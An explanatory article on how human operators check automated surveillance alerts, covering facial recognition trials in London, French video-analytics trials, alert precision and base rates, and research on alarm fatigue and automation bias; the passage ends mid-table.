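# Human response to automated surveillance alerts: who checks them, who acts on them and who can see the feed

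## What an automated alert is and how often it is right

An automated surveillance alert is a message from a machine that it has detected an event, person, vehicle or piece of text that someone set it to look for. Police forces, transport operators, border agencies, schools and AI companies use these machines, and they generally say that a person decides what happens next. The person who receives the alert, called the operator, dismisses it or passes it on, and somebody may then send an officer, a guard or a teacher to deal with it.

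Automated alerts exist because cameras produce far more video than operators can watch. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains, but only a few dozen video operators. These figures come from the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a French trial of video software around the 2024 Paris Olympics. Software can scan hundreds of video feeds at once, so operators need to look only at the moments it flags. Whether that helps depends on how often the alerts are right and what people do with them.

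### Kinds of system

Video analytics software applies rules to camera images to detect events such as a person crossing a line, a bag standing alone for too long or a vehicle going the wrong way. The French trial also covered crowd density, sudden crowd movements, fires, firearms and people lying on the ground after a fall. The software does not need to identify anyone to detect these things.

Live facial recognition measures each face that passes a camera and compares it with a watchlist, the stored set of faces that the police are looking for. It is called "live" to distinguish it from retrospective searches, in which an officer submits a picture from a past event.

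Plate readers photograph passing vehicles, turn the number plate into text and check it against a list, such as one of stolen cars. Gunshot detectors are networks of microphones whose software sorts gunfire from other bangs and estimates where the sound came from by comparing when it reached each microphone. Weapon detection software scans camera images for the shape of a gun. Text monitoring software scans messages for signs of suicide or planned violence. A school may run it on pupils' accounts, or an AI company on conversations with its own chatbot.

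Several of these can appear on one screen. Hundreds of American police departments have a real-time crime center, a room or software platform that brings together data from many sources. According to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026), the newer ones combine plate readers, gunshot detectors, video analytics, body cameras and emergency-call data.

### Being alerted and searching a database

The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork with the Los Angeles Police Department, distinguishes query-based from alert-based systems. In a query-based system, an officer submits a search, such as looking up a number plate during a traffic stop. In an alert-based system, the officer specifies in advance what is of interest and is notified when it appears. For example, a detective can draw a boundary on a map and receive a message whenever a court issues a new warrant inside it. Staff at a dispatch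 centre used to choose which news of wanted people to broadcast. Brayne found that people were much less involved in sending out the automated alerts.

Accuracy also depends on whether a system answers queries or sends alerts. A query usually starts with somebody who has already caught an officer's attention, and each search takes the officer a little time. An alert system checks everyone who passes, and almost all of them are of no interest to the police. Plate readers can support both alerts and queries, since they compare each plate with a list on the spot and store the reading for an investigator to search later.

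### One alert, from watchlist to record

The example here is a commuter crossing the concourse at London Euston while British Transport Police are using live facial recognition cameras. The force began a six-month trial of the technology on 11 February 2026, and most of what follows comes from its own description.

Before the deployment, officers compile a watchlist of people who are wanted by the police or courts, or who are under court orders with conditions. Officers choose the names at this stage but do not yet judge any alerts. *Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations* (McKay, 2026) quotes Fraser Sampson, a former UK surveillance camera commissioner who now works for a company that runs facial recognition in shops, as saying, "Everything depends on the police watchlists." Video analytics uses a rule instead of a watchlist. For example, a French operator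 might ask for an alert when more than ten people stand packed together at over five per square metre.

When a person walks into view, the software compares their face with each face on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1. It then checks the score against a threshold, the minimum for an alert. No person takes part in either step, though someone chooses the threshold beforehand. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, the software discards scores below the threshold, and no operator sees them. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the running log of the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, shows a threshold of 0.64 for every deployment from January to early September. National police guidance asks forces to set a threshold that catches as many true matches as possible while keeping false ones at an acceptable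 rate, but Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* found nothing in law that told forces which threshold to use.

When the score clears the threshold, an alert reaches an operator, who checks the image or other evidence. This check is called verification, and it is what most people picture as the "human in the loop". At a railway station, an officer compares the camera image with the commuter and decides whether to speak to them. The Metropolitan Police say in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. How many errors a review can catch depends on the information the operator has. The software in the French trial showed operators the type of event but did not mark what had triggered the alert on the picture. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, would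 have liked such a marking, while SNCF preferred its staff to judge the picture without a hint.

Dispatch, the decision to send someone, may belong to the same officer or to somebody else. At RATP, operators in a separate room made a first assessment and contacted the security control room if the danger looked real. The control room then decided whether to intervene. This put two people in the loop, but the second heard only about the alerts that the first had passed on. In the London borough of Croydon, the Metropolitan Police had staff monitor cameras on lampposts remotely while officers waited in the street to make the stops, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

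During the encounter that follows, an officer can ask the commuter for a name and look at a document, which nobody can do with a photograph. The officer can still correct a false alarm at this point, but police have already stopped an innocent person. An organisation that promises a human in the loop could mean any of these people, but only those at verification, dispatch or the encounter can stop a particular mistake.

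Last, someone records what happened, which also takes judgement. The Metropolitan Police log lists the watchlist size, the threshold, the number of faces, the true and false alerts, whether each alert was confirmed, and whether it ended in an arrest, another outcome or no action. Between January and early September 2026, the force recorded more than 30 unconfirmed alerts as true and none as false. These are a small share of the total, and there may be a good reason for recording them this way. An operator might judge two images a clear match and then lose the person in the crowd. But the count of true alerts still depends partly on the opinion of the people whose checking it is supposed to measure.

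Records can also omit the software. When an SNCF operator followed up an alert about a trespasser in a railway tunnel, the official report of the offence named the operator who saw it but did not mention the software.

### Four outcomes, and alerts that are correct but useless

The Comité d'évaluation uses abandoned bags to explain the four possible outcomes. An alert is correct (a true positive, in statistics) if someone has abandoned a bag, and a false alarm (a false positive) if no one has. If the software raises no alert, the outcome is a miss (a false negative) when there is an abandoned bag and a correct silence (a true negative) when there isn't. False alarms waste operators' time and, in large numbers, wear down their trust. Misses leave operators unaware that anything has happened.

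Some alerts are hard to classify. Suppose a suitcase appears alone on the screen for a minute because its owner is just outside the camera's view. The alert could be called a false alarm because the bag was never abandoned, but the software did what its settings required, and an operator might well want to take a look. An alert about a maintenance worker on a closed stretch of track is more clearly an irrelevant alert, because the software has correctly found a person in a forbidden area but nobody needs to act.

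An alert system's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether irrelevant alerts count as correct. SNCF staff treated brooms, buckets and cleaning machines as irrelevant, and luggage, gas bottles and opaque bin bags as worth checking. Of 270 abandoned-object alerts, SNCF counted 102 (38%) as correct but only 21 (8%) as relevant.

### Why rare targets make for wrong alerts

A system's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Three numbers determine it. The base rate is how common targets are among everything the system scans. The detection rate is the share of targets that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that do.

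Multiply the base rate by the detection rate, and the result is the share of all passers-by who trigger a correct alert. Multiply the remaining share of the crowd by the false-alarm rate, and the result is the share who trigger a false one. Precision is the correct alerts divided by all the alerts:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

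Now suppose 1,000,000 people pass a camera, 100 of them are on the watchlist (a base rate of one in 10,000), and the software detects 90% of those 100. The results below are for two false-alarm rates.

| | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 90 | 90 |
| Misses | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Correct silences | about 998,900 | about 999,890 |
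| Precision | 8% | 90% |

At the higher rate, the software correctly handles 99.9% of the people who are not on the watchlist, yet 11 out of every 12 alerts point to the wrong person. This is because 0.1% of a million people produces about 1,000 false alerts, while detecting 90% of the hundred people on the watchlist produces only 90 correct ones. Precision exceeds 50% only when the false-alarm rate is below the base rate times the detection rate, which in this example is 0.009%, or about one false alarm for every 11,000 people.

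Precision depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist, as well as on the software. If only one person in the million is on the watchlist, the better software in the table will produce on average 0.9 correct alerts and the same ten false alarms, so precision falls back to 8%.

The example is also optimistic in assuming that detection stays at 90% throughout. A police force that raises the threshold to avoid false alarms will usually miss more of the people it is looking for.

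British officials have used the 0.1% rate in practice, as the target for an immigration-enforcement trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The trial covered about 7,500 faces and produced no false alerts. If the target counts false alerts per face, a system that only just met it would have produced seven or eight, so the result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even a system with a false-alert rate of 0.03%, 30 times the better rate in the table, would produce no false alerts in 7,500 faces about one time in ten.

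Two larger trials in London come close to a natural experiment on how the base rate affects precision. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras during the Croydon pilot, and the Metropolitan Police, in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, report one false alert. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces over 18 deployments between February and July 2026, and McKay reports that their only alert was false. The two systems therefore raised false alarms at nearly the same rate, roughly one per half-million faces. Precision in the railway trial was zero, since it had no correct alerts. The Croydon pilot led to 37 arrests for breaches of court conditions, among many others, and if just those 37 began with correct alerts, its precision was at least 37 in 38, or 97%.

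The difference was probably the number of wanted people in the crowd. EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* reports that the railway force said it had deliberately set a high bar for the kind of offender it was looking for. Serious offenders are rarer than people who have broken a court condition, and the force tried to improve its odds by choosing stations where its data suggested they would pass. In Croydon town centre, by contrast, a single deployment on 9 January 2026 produced eight true alerts from 7,720 faces, or about one in a thousand. That is ten times the base rate in the worked example, even without counting any wanted people the system missed.

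The comparison has a weakness, though, because an absence of correct alerts can mean either that nobody on the watchlist passed the camera or that the software missed someone who did. British Transport Police say that during the trial they found people wanted by the courts and made arrests for offences including assault and theft, none of them directly from an alert. If any of those people were on the watchlist and had walked past the camera, the software missed them. A single false alarm per trial is also weak evidence for a rate, and the true rate for either system could easily be several times higher.

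### How one system gets two error rates

The log entry for Croydon on 9 January lists nine alerts, one of them false. The force gives the false alert rate as 0.01%, but 11% of the alerts listed were false.

Both calculations are correct. The police divide false alerts by the number of faces that the system scanned, and the other method divides them by the number of alerts. The gap can be enormous:

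| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, 9 January 2026 | 7,720 | 9 | 1 | 0.01% | 11% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Railway trial, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

The alert counts for 2024–25 come from POST, and the number of faces from BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The railway trial was the most accurate of the three by the per-face measure but failed completely by the per-alert measure, a result the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) described as a "100% fail" rate. The Metropolitan Police used the per-face measure to defend their own system after winning a court case over it, citing 12 false alerts in a year out of more than three million faces.

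Whether to use the per-face or the per-alert rate depends on the question. A shopper who wants to know how likely the cameras are to flag them by mistake on a trip into town needs the per-face rate, which is reassuring. An officer who has just received an alert needs the per-alert rate, because the thousands of people who set off nothing have no bearing on whether this alert is right. The per-face rate is also a poor guide to a system that rarely raises an alert, because it can be tiny even when every alert is wrong, as the railway trial shows.

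A software maker can use a third denominator, the number of comparisons. The system compares every face with every entry on the watchlist, so it made 17,909 comparisons for each passer-by in Croydon on 9 January. If the chance of a false match were one in a billion per comparison, it would be about one in 56,000 per face, and a longer watchlist would raise the chance per face.

Even when an alert identifies the right person, its relevance can be disputed. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged by the Metropolitan Police system were not wanted for arrest. Official figures give this some support, since 2,067 true alerts in 2024–25 led to 962 arrests, fewer than half. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March 2026, the system raised 15 alerts, all of them true, and 12 ended in no action. Watchlists include people under court conditions, whom officers may stop, check and let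 go. A police force can consider such an alert a success while a critic considers the stop needless, and better software would not resolve that disagreement.

### Why misses seldom appear in the figures

None of these rates measures how many wanted people the software missed. To count them, as the Comité d'évaluation points out, human operators would have to watch all the video and compare their findings with the software's, but organisations buy the software because they do not have those operators.

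The committee asked several times for checks on a sample of the footage instead. Only some of the organisations in the French trial did this, and only occasionally. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a Paralympic venue, the software had detected two police patrols entering a restricted zone. It would have been easy to check whether other patrols had also entered, but nobody did until the committee insisted. The police then found that there had been no others. The committee also wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or walking into a forbidden area, and see whether an alert followed. This takes less work than watching all the footage and works for bags and trespassers, but it is harder to do for stampedes.

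Without such checks, a high precision figure can hide how little a system detects. SNCF reported 100% precision for crowd density, based on five gatherings. Operators in the trial had often set the density threshold high to avoid false alarms, and at the Cannes film festival there were no density alerts as a result. Systems can also miss crowds because of where the cameras are. When SNCF looked into crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, it found that none of the cameras set up to measure density had been in a position to see it.

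British Transport Police immediately and automatically delete the biometric data of anyone who does not set off a facial recognition alert. This protects the public but removes the easiest way to find out later whom the system missed. The force keeps the ordinary video for 31 days, so someone could still search it for missed matches if they had the time and could recognise the faces on the watchlist.

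People interpret a lack of alerts according to what they hoped for. Sampson argued that the police want the technology to help them catch somebody, whereas "success in a shop means no such people coming in." But a day without alerts may mean that no barred customer came in or that the software missed one, and the shopkeeper cannot tell which without watching the door.

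## Why operators ignore some alerts and accept others without checking

Operators sometimes ignore correct alerts and sometimes accept false ones without checking them. Both errors have led to deaths in military operations. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). In 2003 the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles failed in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

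How often an operator makes either mistake depends heavily on how often the machine has been right before.

### Waiting for rare events

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators were missing submarines on their screens. He had people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this kind of sustained attention vigilance, and they call its decline during a watch the vigilance decrement.

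Automated alerts do not solve this problem if nearly all of them are false. Software does not tire, but the operator is still waiting for a rare event, a correct alert. Cybersecurity provides an extreme case. Large organisations employ analysts in security operations centres to check alerts about possible attacks on their computers. At one such centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). An analyst there who spent one minute on each alert would work for about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to find one linked to a real attack.

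After many false alarms, people respond to new alarms more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured it by giving 138 students a demanding task and interrupting them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly half of the alarms when half were true. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

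Probability matching, which means answering alarms at the same rate as they turn out to be true, is a poor strategy unless the person can tell which alarms are true. Suppose 75% are true and a student answers three out of four at random. The student makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), whereas answering every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If only 25% are true, the same strategy leaves three-quarters of the real emergencies unanswered. A surveillance operator can do better by using the picture to decide which alerts to ignore, rather than simply answering fewer of them.

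Irrelevant alerts may have the same effect as false ones. Only 8% of SNCF's abandoned-object alerts were relevant, and an operator who followed up alerts at the same rate would check about one in twelve. This is an extrapolation, because Bliss and his colleagues tested no rate below 25%.

Hospital staff who hear monitors all day talk about alarm fatigue, and cybersecurity analysts talk about alert fatigue. Both terms are broader than the cry-wolf effect, because the volume of alerts can wear people down even when many of them are correct. Ndichu and colleagues propose a measurable definition, under which a site has a fatigue problem when at least one of three figures exceeds what it can tolerate: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label as attacks, or the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. The evidence for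 falling accuracy is thin and comes mostly from analysts' own accounts.

Tired analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole categories of alert, skimming the queue by severity, and relying too much on the severity scores their software assigns. An analyst can therefore commit both failures at once, ignoring most alerts because they are usually wrong while trusting the same software's scores to choose which ones to ignore.

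### Compliance and reliance

An operator can trust an alert system in two ways. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from action as long as there is no alert. For example, a guard complies by running to the platform when the screen flashes, and relies on the system by turning to other work while the screen shows no alert.

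In principle, operators' compliance with alerts should depend only on precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and their reliance on silence should depend only on the share of silences that are correct. If a system raises many false alarms but never misses anything, its operator should doubt every alert but trust the silence completely.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge. Reading the gauge took mental arithmetic, and the students had to press a key when it left its safe range. One group had no help, and another had a voice alert that was always right. A third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, a precision of 56%. The last group's alert raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the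 students with faulty alerts which kind of mistake to expect.

The misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone alert reacted to it in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect one (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone alert took 1.69 seconds, longer than students with no alert (0.91 seconds). They still accepted 93% of the correct alerts, so they were not ignoring them. Apparently they checked the gauge each time before pressing the key.

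False alarms unexpectedly reduced reliance. Because this alert never missed a failure, students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alert was silent. They kept looking anyway, and followed the target less accurately than students with no alert. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, had already provided some evidence of this from eye-tracking. Frequent false alerts drew people's gaze to the gauges and away from their other tasks as they flew simulated drones.

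False alarms seem to damage trust in a machine more than misses do, perhaps partly because a false alarm is obvious at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this explanation in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning* by making both kinds of mistake equally visible. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, with a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", and learned after every trial whether they had been right. When only 75% of the red cues were correct, the students stopped relying on the green ones, even though 90% of those were correct. But less accurate green cues did not change how they responded to red ones, so visibility cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes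 them check more.

If findings from students also hold for control room operators, lowering the alert threshold to catch every trespasser will make operators respond more slowly to alerts and leave them less attention for everything else on their screens.

### Complacency and automation bias

Over-reliance on automation is called complacency when someone monitors a machine poorly because they assume it is working, and automation bias when they tend to follow its output without enough checking or miss what it did not flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of research on both, found complacency where people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention.

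The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked on the subject with NASA in the 1990s, divided the resulting errors into omissions and commissions. An omission error is too much reliance, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. A commission error is too much compliance, in which a person follows a wrong alert without checking it against other evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it.

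Their best-known experiment appears in a report to NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*. Eighty students worked through 100 events in a simulated cockpit, and half of the students had an automated aid that told them when to act. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their gauges were always right, so a glance at the gauges would have exposed every mistake.

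Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. They seem to have saved themselves the effort of checking because it would usually have told them nothing new. Overall, they still did better than the students who had no aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84. An organisation that introduced such an aid could truthfully report better results, even though its staff had become more than ten times as likely to miss the events on which the aid failed.

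Professionals make the same mistakes. In one flight-simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, though the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their results overall, but experts changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's estimate at a rate of about 7%. Earlier research in other branches of medicine found rates between 6% and 11%.

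People probably watch a machine more closely when they see it fail often. In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students caught 95% of the failures that the alert missed, while students in Skitka's experiment caught only 59% of the events that their aid missed. The most likely reason for the difference is that Dixon's alert missed four out of five failures, and the students found out after every trial, while Skitka's aid missed six events in a hundred. This fits a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

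This is a problem for accurate surveillance software. At the Metropolitan Police's error rate for 2024–25, an officer would check about 200 facial recognition alerts for each false one. This reverses the usual vigilance problem, because the rare event the officer must stay alert for is now the false alarm.

### What an operator adds to a machine

An operator who checks alerts works in series with the machine and sees only what it passes on. Such an operator can remove false alarms but cannot recover a miss, so the share of targets that the two of them detect together can only stay the same or fall. How much the operator helps depends on two numbers, the share of correct alerts they accept and the share of false alarms they accept:

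ratio of correct to false alerts after checking = ratio before checking × (share of correct alerts accepted ÷ share of false alarms accepted)

If an operator accepts 80% of correct alerts and 10% of false ones, the ratio of correct to false alerts is eight times higher among the accepted alerts than among all alerts. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of a million passers-by, 100 of them on the watchlist.

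| Software's false-alarm rate | What the operator does | Correct alerts passed on | False alarms passed on | Wanted people missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Confirms everything | 90 | about 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 0.1% | Clears 90% of false alarms, rejects 20% of correct alerts | 72 | about 100 | 28 | 42% |
| 0.1% | Passes on 8% of alerts at random | 7 | about 80 | 93 | 8% |
| 0.001% | Confirms everything | 90 | about 10 | 10 | 90% |
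| 0.001% | Clears 90% of false alarms, rejects 20% of correct alerts | 72 | about 1 | 28 | 99% |

An operator who confirms every alert adds only a delay. Responding to too many alerts by answering a random 8% of them does more harm, because precision stays the same and nearly all the wanted people get away.

The careful operator is worth having with the poorer software, because 900 innocent people avoid a stop for every 18 wanted people missed. With the better software, the same operator dismisses only nine false alarms and still misses 18 wanted people. Precision rises from 90% to 99%, but it doesn't account for those missed detections. Whether sparing one innocent person justifies missing two wanted people depends on why the police want them and what happens during a stop.

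Real operators fall somewhere in between. The students with the false-alarm-prone alert accepted 93% of correct alerts and 35% of false ones, which would raise precision from 56% to 77%. Skitka's students accepted 65% of wrong instructions from a much more accurate machine. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but the difference is consistent with people checking less when a machine is usually right. The two shares in the formula therefore vary with the alerts an operator has received. Frequent false alarms lower the share of correct alerts that the operator accepts, and a long run of correct alerts raises the share of false ones accepted.

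The formula also treats every false alarm as equally easy to clear. In facial recognition, many false alarms involve people who look alike, and those pairs may be as hard for a person to tell apart as for the software.

Adding a person can even make the results worse. In the blurred-digit experiment, students who had both the picture and the cue did worse than they would have by ignoring the picture and following the cue, because they gave the cue too little weight. Wiczorek and colleagues scored them on a scale where zero is guessing. Following the more accurate cues would have scored 3.03, but the students scored 2.05 in their first block of trials with cues and 2.39 in their second. This result applies mainly to cases in which the machine sees better than the person, though, and the students had two seconds to look at a deliberately blurred image. A station operator usually has information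 that the software lacks, such as the cleaners' rota.

### Time pressure and workload

Evidence is divided on whether people rely more on automation when they are hurried. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts limited time for half of the images. Time pressure did not make the experts switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often, but when they did switch under pressure, they ended up further from the truth. In general, they also moved their estimates closer to the AI's when time was limited. The paper cites a 2008 experiment in which people depended on automation more when time was short, and a 2022 experiment in which they depended on it less.

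These results may differ because people in a hurry tend to do whatever is quickest, which depends on the system. A rushed operator will probably accept an alert if accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason, but will probably ignore an alert that disappears when nobody responds. Time pressure would then produce over-reliance in one control room and neglect in another. None of the experiments here tested this directly.

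Researchers also disagree about the role of workload. Parasuraman and Manzey tied complacency to handling several tasks at once, but researchers have since found automation bias in people with only one task, and suspect that it depends on how hard the machine's output is to verify. An aid doesn't necessarily reduce workload either. The students in Skitka's experiment found the work just as difficult with the aid as without it, and did no better at the manual tracking task, which the aid should have freed them to concentrate on.

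The pathologists with more professional experience, and those who were more confident in their unaided estimates, depended less on the AI. But those who were more confident while using the AI depended on it more, so an operator who feels sure of an answer may feel that way because the machine suggested it.

### Do officials defer to algorithms?

Most participants in these experiments were students. Studies closer to government had more mixed results, and some found no general automation bias.

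Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, which might be wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

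The problem with that reading is that participants scored close to chance even in the practice rounds, which had no time limit and hid nothing. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, while guessing would average 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The 23% also includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so it is not a rate of automation bias. Participants switched more in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined a shorter time limit with a more obscured aircraft, so they do not settle the argument about time pressure.

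The 9,000 were ordinary members of the public. Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The cadets switched 14% of the time, compared with 23% for the comparison group. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. In the rounds where a careful look could settle the answer, members of the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials.

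The paper suggests that military education helps cadets judge when to trust AI, but does not claim to prove this. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, and people who can do a task need less help with it. If so, teaching operators to read the images may help more than teaching them about AI.

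In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three Dutch experiments, with 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants. None of the three groups followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it among the civil servants, who took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in pursuing parents over childcare benefits. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more cautious.

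In *"Just like I thought"* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. Explaining the AI's reasoning did not increase their trust.

The results differ from those of the cockpit experiments partly because the studies made different comparisons. Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, and found that the aid led people into errors. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human adviser, so by their measure someone who accepts bad advice as readily from a person as from an algorithm shows no automation bias. Both findings can be true, but when police stop an innocent person because of a false alert, the harm to that person is the same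 even if the officer would have believed a colleague's mistake just as easily.

The studies also differ in when people saw the advice. In the aircraft task they committed to an answer first, and the police officers had professional judgement to weigh against the recommendation. In the simulated cockpit, the aid's message was often the first sign that anything was happening. Surveillance alerts are more like the cockpit, because the operator is generally not looking at that camera until the software flags it. Rates from experiments in which people answer first, such as the 9% for the public and the 7% for the pathologists, may therefore be too low for a control room. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) similarly concludes from earlier research that the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether people will follow an algorithm too much or too little.

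Selective adherence matters most when an operator already has an opinion. A guard who distrusts a certain kind of passenger may carefully check the alerts that seem unlikely and accept the ones that confirm the distrust without checking them. That guard could clear 90% of false alarms overall, as in the worked example, and still pass on most of the false alarms about that kind of passenger.

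## Checking a flagged face: what operators add to facial recognition

For facial recognition, researchers have measured how often people accept correct matches and how often they accept false ones. These two rates determine how much an operator helps.

The software turns each face into a list of numbers, typically 128 to 512, and compares the two lists to produce a similarity score (Carragher and Hancock, 2022, *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*). When the score clears the threshold, the operator has to judge from the two pictures whether they show the same person.

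People are very good at recognising faces they know, but the faces on a watchlist usually belong to strangers. In standard tests with pairs of strangers' faces, the average person gets 10% to 30% wrong, according to Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. Checking faces for a living doesn't reliably help. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them, and the officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but length of service did not predict which ones.

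That result matters for officers on the street as well as operators in the control room. An officer who compares the watchlist photograph with the person's face is only repeating the operator's test, and needs a name or a record to establish more than a resemblance.

### Why the software's mistakes are hard to spot

Facial recognition software makes face matching harder for the person checking its results, because it picks out the most similar faces from a huge number. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using a system that Australian passport staff used to detect fraud. The software compared an applicant's photograph with more than a million others and returned the eight most similar. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant's earlier passport photograph or say that it was missing. It was present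 half of the time.

The 24 passport staff who reviewed such lists in their daily work were right 48% of the time, the same as a comparison group of 48 students and members of the public. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. Seven specialist examiners, who spent much of their working day comparing faces, were right 69% of the time. They missed the applicant's photograph as often as the other two groups but were less likely to pick the wrong person.

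This was a database search, the kind that has sometimes led to wrongful arrests. It was harder than judging one live alert because the operator had eight lookalikes to consider and the adults' photographs were almost ten years apart on average. But a watchlist search also finds lookalikes by comparing many faces and keeping the closest.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, came closer to the conditions of a live alert by showing people one pair at a time. They ran four commercial algorithms on about nine million pairs of high-quality photographs and collected the false matches each would make at different thresholds. 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person, without seeing the software's answer. They wrongly accepted about 9% of the false matches that only a loose threshold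 would let through, but 21% of those that survived a strict one, which removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the operator with the convincing ones.

It does not follow that a loose threshold is safer. The table applies the volunteers' error rates to a million comparisons between different people.

| False matches the threshold allows | False matches reaching the operator | False matches the operator accepts |
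|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 |

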